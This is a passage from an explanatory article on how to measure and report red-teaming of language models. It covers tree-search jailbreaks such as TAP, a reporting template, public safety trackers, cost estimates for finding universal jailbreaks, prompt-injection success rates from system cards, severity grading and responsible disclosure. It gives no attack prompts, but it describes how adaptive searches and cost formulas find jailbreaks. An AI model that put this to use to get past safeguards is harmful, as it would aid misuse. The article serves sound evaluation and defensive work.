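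Importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating rare events with fewer samples, draws replies from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 such samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most queries. This tenfold reduction in samples would change Kaur's limit fundamentally only if it grew as the harm became rarer.

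*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) is closer to a tree search. Its program monitors replies as the model writes them and samples more continuations of the partial replies that look most informative. It uses weights to correct for this extra sampling, so it can still estimate how often the original model would produce the harmful output. TAP keeps no such weights when it prunes, so a tester can't convert its failures into an estimate of how rare the harmful output is in ordinary use.

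## Reporting a result and reading one that others report

A reader needs the number of campaigns, the number of successes and the search's success rate on a positive control to judge what a search shows. Developers rarely publish these figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one measure with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none that showed how strongly the results were correlated. Developers usually have this information by the end of a test, so reporting it would take little extra work.

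### A template for one test

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a tester completes for each model and category of harm before anyone uses the result as evidence of safety. The template covers any kind of failed test, so it has only one line for the procedure. A tree search also needs lines for the shape of the tree, the attacker model and the evaluator. The table adapts the template to the recipe company's first test, with invented details.

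| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Assistant version 3.2, tested 2–6 March, with its system prompt and output filter on and a temperature of 0.7 |
| Threat model | A customer with an ordinary account who sends up to 100 text messages, each in a new conversation |
| Seeds | 50 off-topic requests from February's logs, five in each of ten categories; ten others for choosing the settings |
| Models | Attacker model, evaluator and success judge, each with its exact version and instructions |
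| Search | Tree of complete prompts; b = 4, w = 4, d = 7; off-topic check on; random tie-breaking |
| Cap | K = 100 queries to the target per seed |
| Stopping rule | The first success that a person confirms, or the cap |
| Restarts | From the seed, whenever a tree ends before the cap; all attempts count towards K |
| Baseline | 1 of 50 seeds succeeded without modification |
| Result | 20 of 50 seeds (40%), using 3,611 queries |
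| Success curve | 1 seed within 1 attempt, 6 within 10, 11 within 25, 16 within 50, 20 within 100 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 26% to 55%, or about 24% to 56% if seeds in a category resemble each other (ρ = 0.1) |
| Judge errors | A person rejected 6 of the judge's 26 reported successes and found no successes among 200 randomly chosen rejected replies |
| Attacker refusals | 31, all resolved by asking again; no seeds excluded |
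| Controls | 45 of 50 on the older assistant, 5 of 50 on an acceptable version, 14 of 50 with random selection of nodes |

The company can write every row above the baseline before the search starts. Kaur recommends registering such choices in advance, so that nobody can adjust the categories or the threshold to suit the results.

The judge rejected 200 replies that were found to contain no successes, but the true rate of successes among rejected replies could still be as high as 1.5%. The 30 failed campaigns produced 3,000 rejected replies, so the judge could have missed as many as 45 successes.

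### The claim that the test supports

The company could summarise the result like this:

> In March, our search got version 3.2 of the assistant to fulfil 20 of 50 off-topic requests within 100 attempts each. For similar requests from the same logs, we estimate a success rate of 26% to 55%. A better attacker with the same access could succeed more often.

It would be wrong to report that the assistant resists 60% of jailbreaks, since the 40% success rate is only a floor. With a higher cap on attempts, this search might well have exceeded 40%, since four of the 20 successes came in the last 50 attempts.

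A test that finds no harmful replies needs the same care. Kaur gives the example of 520 prompts that draw none, in a category where harm may occur once in 10,000 replies. The developer should report an upper bound of one in 174 on the rate of harmful replies, instead of just writing that it observed none.

### A probability, a price and an index

Three public trackers that compare the safeguards of current models use different units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would pay to find a reusable jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

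| Tracker | A better score is | Where the attacks come from |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Lower | Public contests between human red-teamers |
| Timm and colleagues | Higher | Combinations of 67 mostly public techniques |
| Artificial Analysis | Higher | Four public evaluations and a set of common adversarial techniques |

None of these scores measures how a model holds up against a tree search.

In November 2026, Gray Swan scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. These scores are for an attacker who tries once. If 1.4% is an average over many requests, the success rate after 100 independent attempts at each request could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how much the single-attempt success rate varies between requests.

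The success rate in Gray Swan's November contest depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per participant. Each message counts as one attempt, so a ten-message conversation counts as ten. Participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, achieved at least one break. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts.

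### The price of a reusable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues tested four models in July 2026. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain. If it worked at least half the time, they tried it on another 24, and they ran only the candidates that passed both rounds on all 72.

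| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $58 per jailbreak is the cost of the random search on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. It covers model usage but not the work of building the tools, so it isn't a market price. It also depends heavily on the list of candidates. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, so an attacker with that list would need fewer than two tries on average.

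A second method estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one jailbreak:

```
cost = price per attempt
       × attempts per candidate
       × candidates tried before one works
       × correction for near-duplicate jailbreaks
```

This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and extends the test to 103 only if at least half succeed. If 5% of candidates pass the first stage, it makes about 13 attempts per candidate on average. The estimated cost for cyberattacks on Grok is $206, or $954 without the first stage.

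FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost for the same domain as $24, apparently by the simpler method. It also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues note that the method changes the dollar figures but not the models' ranking, so the ranking is the safer result to cite.

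Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this can only be an average. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the share that would work is probably no higher than 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average. At a share of 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within 100 candidates. The $14,200 figure is also the same for every model and for both versions of the attacker, although the formula depends on each model's prices and on the first stage, so it is probably best treated as a rough common threshold.

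Finding no biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it appears, because the automatic judge makes errors. On 600 replies that people had labelled, it wrongly accepted 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the genuine successes. In biology it missed 33%. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The test is not impossible to meet, since ten biology jailbreaks passed it on the earlier Grok 4.3.

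The largest omission is adaptive search. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that change in response to the target's replies, such as TAP. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with both static and adaptive attacks. In about 50,000 attempts on each model, static attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which an attacker model rewrote its prompts after refusals, usually once or twice. AI4I counted individual successes, not universal jailbreaks, so its results don't contradict the leaderboard. But they show that Fable 5's clean record there does not extend to adaptive attacks.

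The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also be measured in time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that every system eventually failed, but that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Measuring in hours includes the human effort that FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out, but the result depends on who is doing the work.

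### An index that mixes two goals

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful requests. To avoid rewarding this, Artificial Analysis averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusal rate.

The index is useful for choosing a product, but it isn't an estimate of attack success. Suppose refusals had two-thirds of the weight. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 99% and answered 72% would also score 90, but it would fail on a tenth as many harmful requests. For someone interested in misuse, the refusal rate is more useful, preferably measured on the adversarial part alone.

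The index also compares different kinds of target. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. These are realistic conditions for an attacker in each case, but a gap between the two groups may reflect the classifiers as much as the models.

The same issue arises with a single developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, Anthropic's service blocked every unmodified request to Fable 5 before the model could reply. A result for Fable therefore largely measures its filters, and applying it to Mythos would be a mistake.

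### Developers' results at several attempt counts

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection results by number of attempts, with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

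These figures are more informative than a single success rate. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of failure per attempt, 98% would fail within 20 attempts. About a fifth of the scenarios had no failures in 200 attempts, so the model must have been more vulnerable in the others. The safeguards helped, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

To interpret the 57.1%, a reader also has to know how the attacker used the 200 attempts. If they were repetitions of one prompt, an attacker who learned from each refusal would probably do better, but if they came from a strong adaptive search, the figure is closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve. The same distinction applies to the US government's 2025 agent-hijacking tests, which also used repeated attempts.

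A headline success rate does not always make clear whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, the model is very robust, but if it is the share of attempts, attacks could have succeeded at least once in up to 56% of scenarios. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but a ranking does not show how often attacks succeed.

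Google DeepMind's 2025 study of prompt injection against Gemini used an adapted version of TAP, a tree search. Its near-total success against one defence is strong evidence that the defence failed against this attack, but the test used a 2025 model and provides little evidence about Gemini 4. Readers can compare the attack's 1,620 queries with a cap of 100 per seed only if they know how many scenarios shared those queries.

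### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A success rate counts a trivial success and a catastrophic one equally. Suppose the recipe company finds two jailbreaks. The first works only for poems about trains and takes 14 carefully worded messages. The second is a paragraph that anyone can paste in front of any request to make the assistant comply. Each could count as one success in a table of 50 seeds, but the company should fix the second one first.

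The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a severity rating in November 2026. As Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports, it resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and grades a jailbreak on three things:

- **Capability gain:** what the attacker can do with the jailbreak that they couldn't do without it.
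- **Scope:** how much the jailbreak unlocks.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use it.

The company's second jailbreak would rate high on scope and ease but low on capability gain, because any free chatbot can write a poem about trains. A jailbreak that gave a novice working instructions for a chemical weapon would be far more serious, even if it worked on only one request.

FAR.AI's leaderboard covers part of this. Its 75% threshold measures scope, and Timm and colleagues also counted how many domains each jailbreak worked in. But they didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so readers can infer little about capability gain from their prices.

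When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, which it developed with partners in Glasswing, its programme for securing software. If developers adopt different scales, the same jailbreak could get different ratings, so a report should name the framework it uses and give the grade for each component as well as the total.

The success rate measures how often a particular search finds a jailbreak, so a severity rating, which describes a jailbreak already found, doesn't replace it. The recipe company could report both by listing its 20 successes by severity.

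### Handling the attacks that a search finds

A successful search produces working attacks, and publishing them would help attackers more than readers. Timm and colleagues released their methods and results but removed operational details. They gave the companies an unredacted version before publication and offer it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. This lets qualified people check the results without giving everyone the prompts.

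Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult for people without such contacts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks they find, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard, so he has relevant experience but also a stake in the issue.

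A private report should include the exact prompts and replies, the model version and settings, the date, and how often each prompt worked when repeated. Without these, the developer may not be able to reproduce the problem or tell whether a later change fixed it.

### Testing again after a repair

The recipe company's updated assistant resisted all 50 original seeds. If the developers used the 20 successful prompts to design the repair, they may have taught the assistant to recognise those requests without making it much more robust in general.

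Resending the old prompts is still a sensible first check because a repair that fails it has not worked, but passing proves little. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of public jailbreaks but thought the underlying techniques might still work, so they adapted the jailbreaks instead of copying them.

The company therefore needs to run another search on new seeds, with the repaired filters active during the search. It should keep the cap, tree shape and models from the first test, and also run the old version on the new seeds in case they are harder. Suppose the search succeeds on 19 of 50 new seeds with the old version and 6 with the repaired one. The repair has clearly helped, but the new success rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%, not the zero suggested by the original seeds. A second search with a different attacker model would show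 whether the improvement depends on the original attacker.

The new test should cover more than the weakness the developers meant to fix. FAR.AI's expert-chosen combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. A test limited to biology would have suggested that the fix was a complete success, but Grok 4.5 had a comparable or greater number in the other four domains, and the random search found more jailbreaks overall.

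The company also has to check that the assistant still answers harmless questions. A filter that blocks every mention of trains would prevent the poem, but it would also block a customer's request for a dining-car soup recipe.
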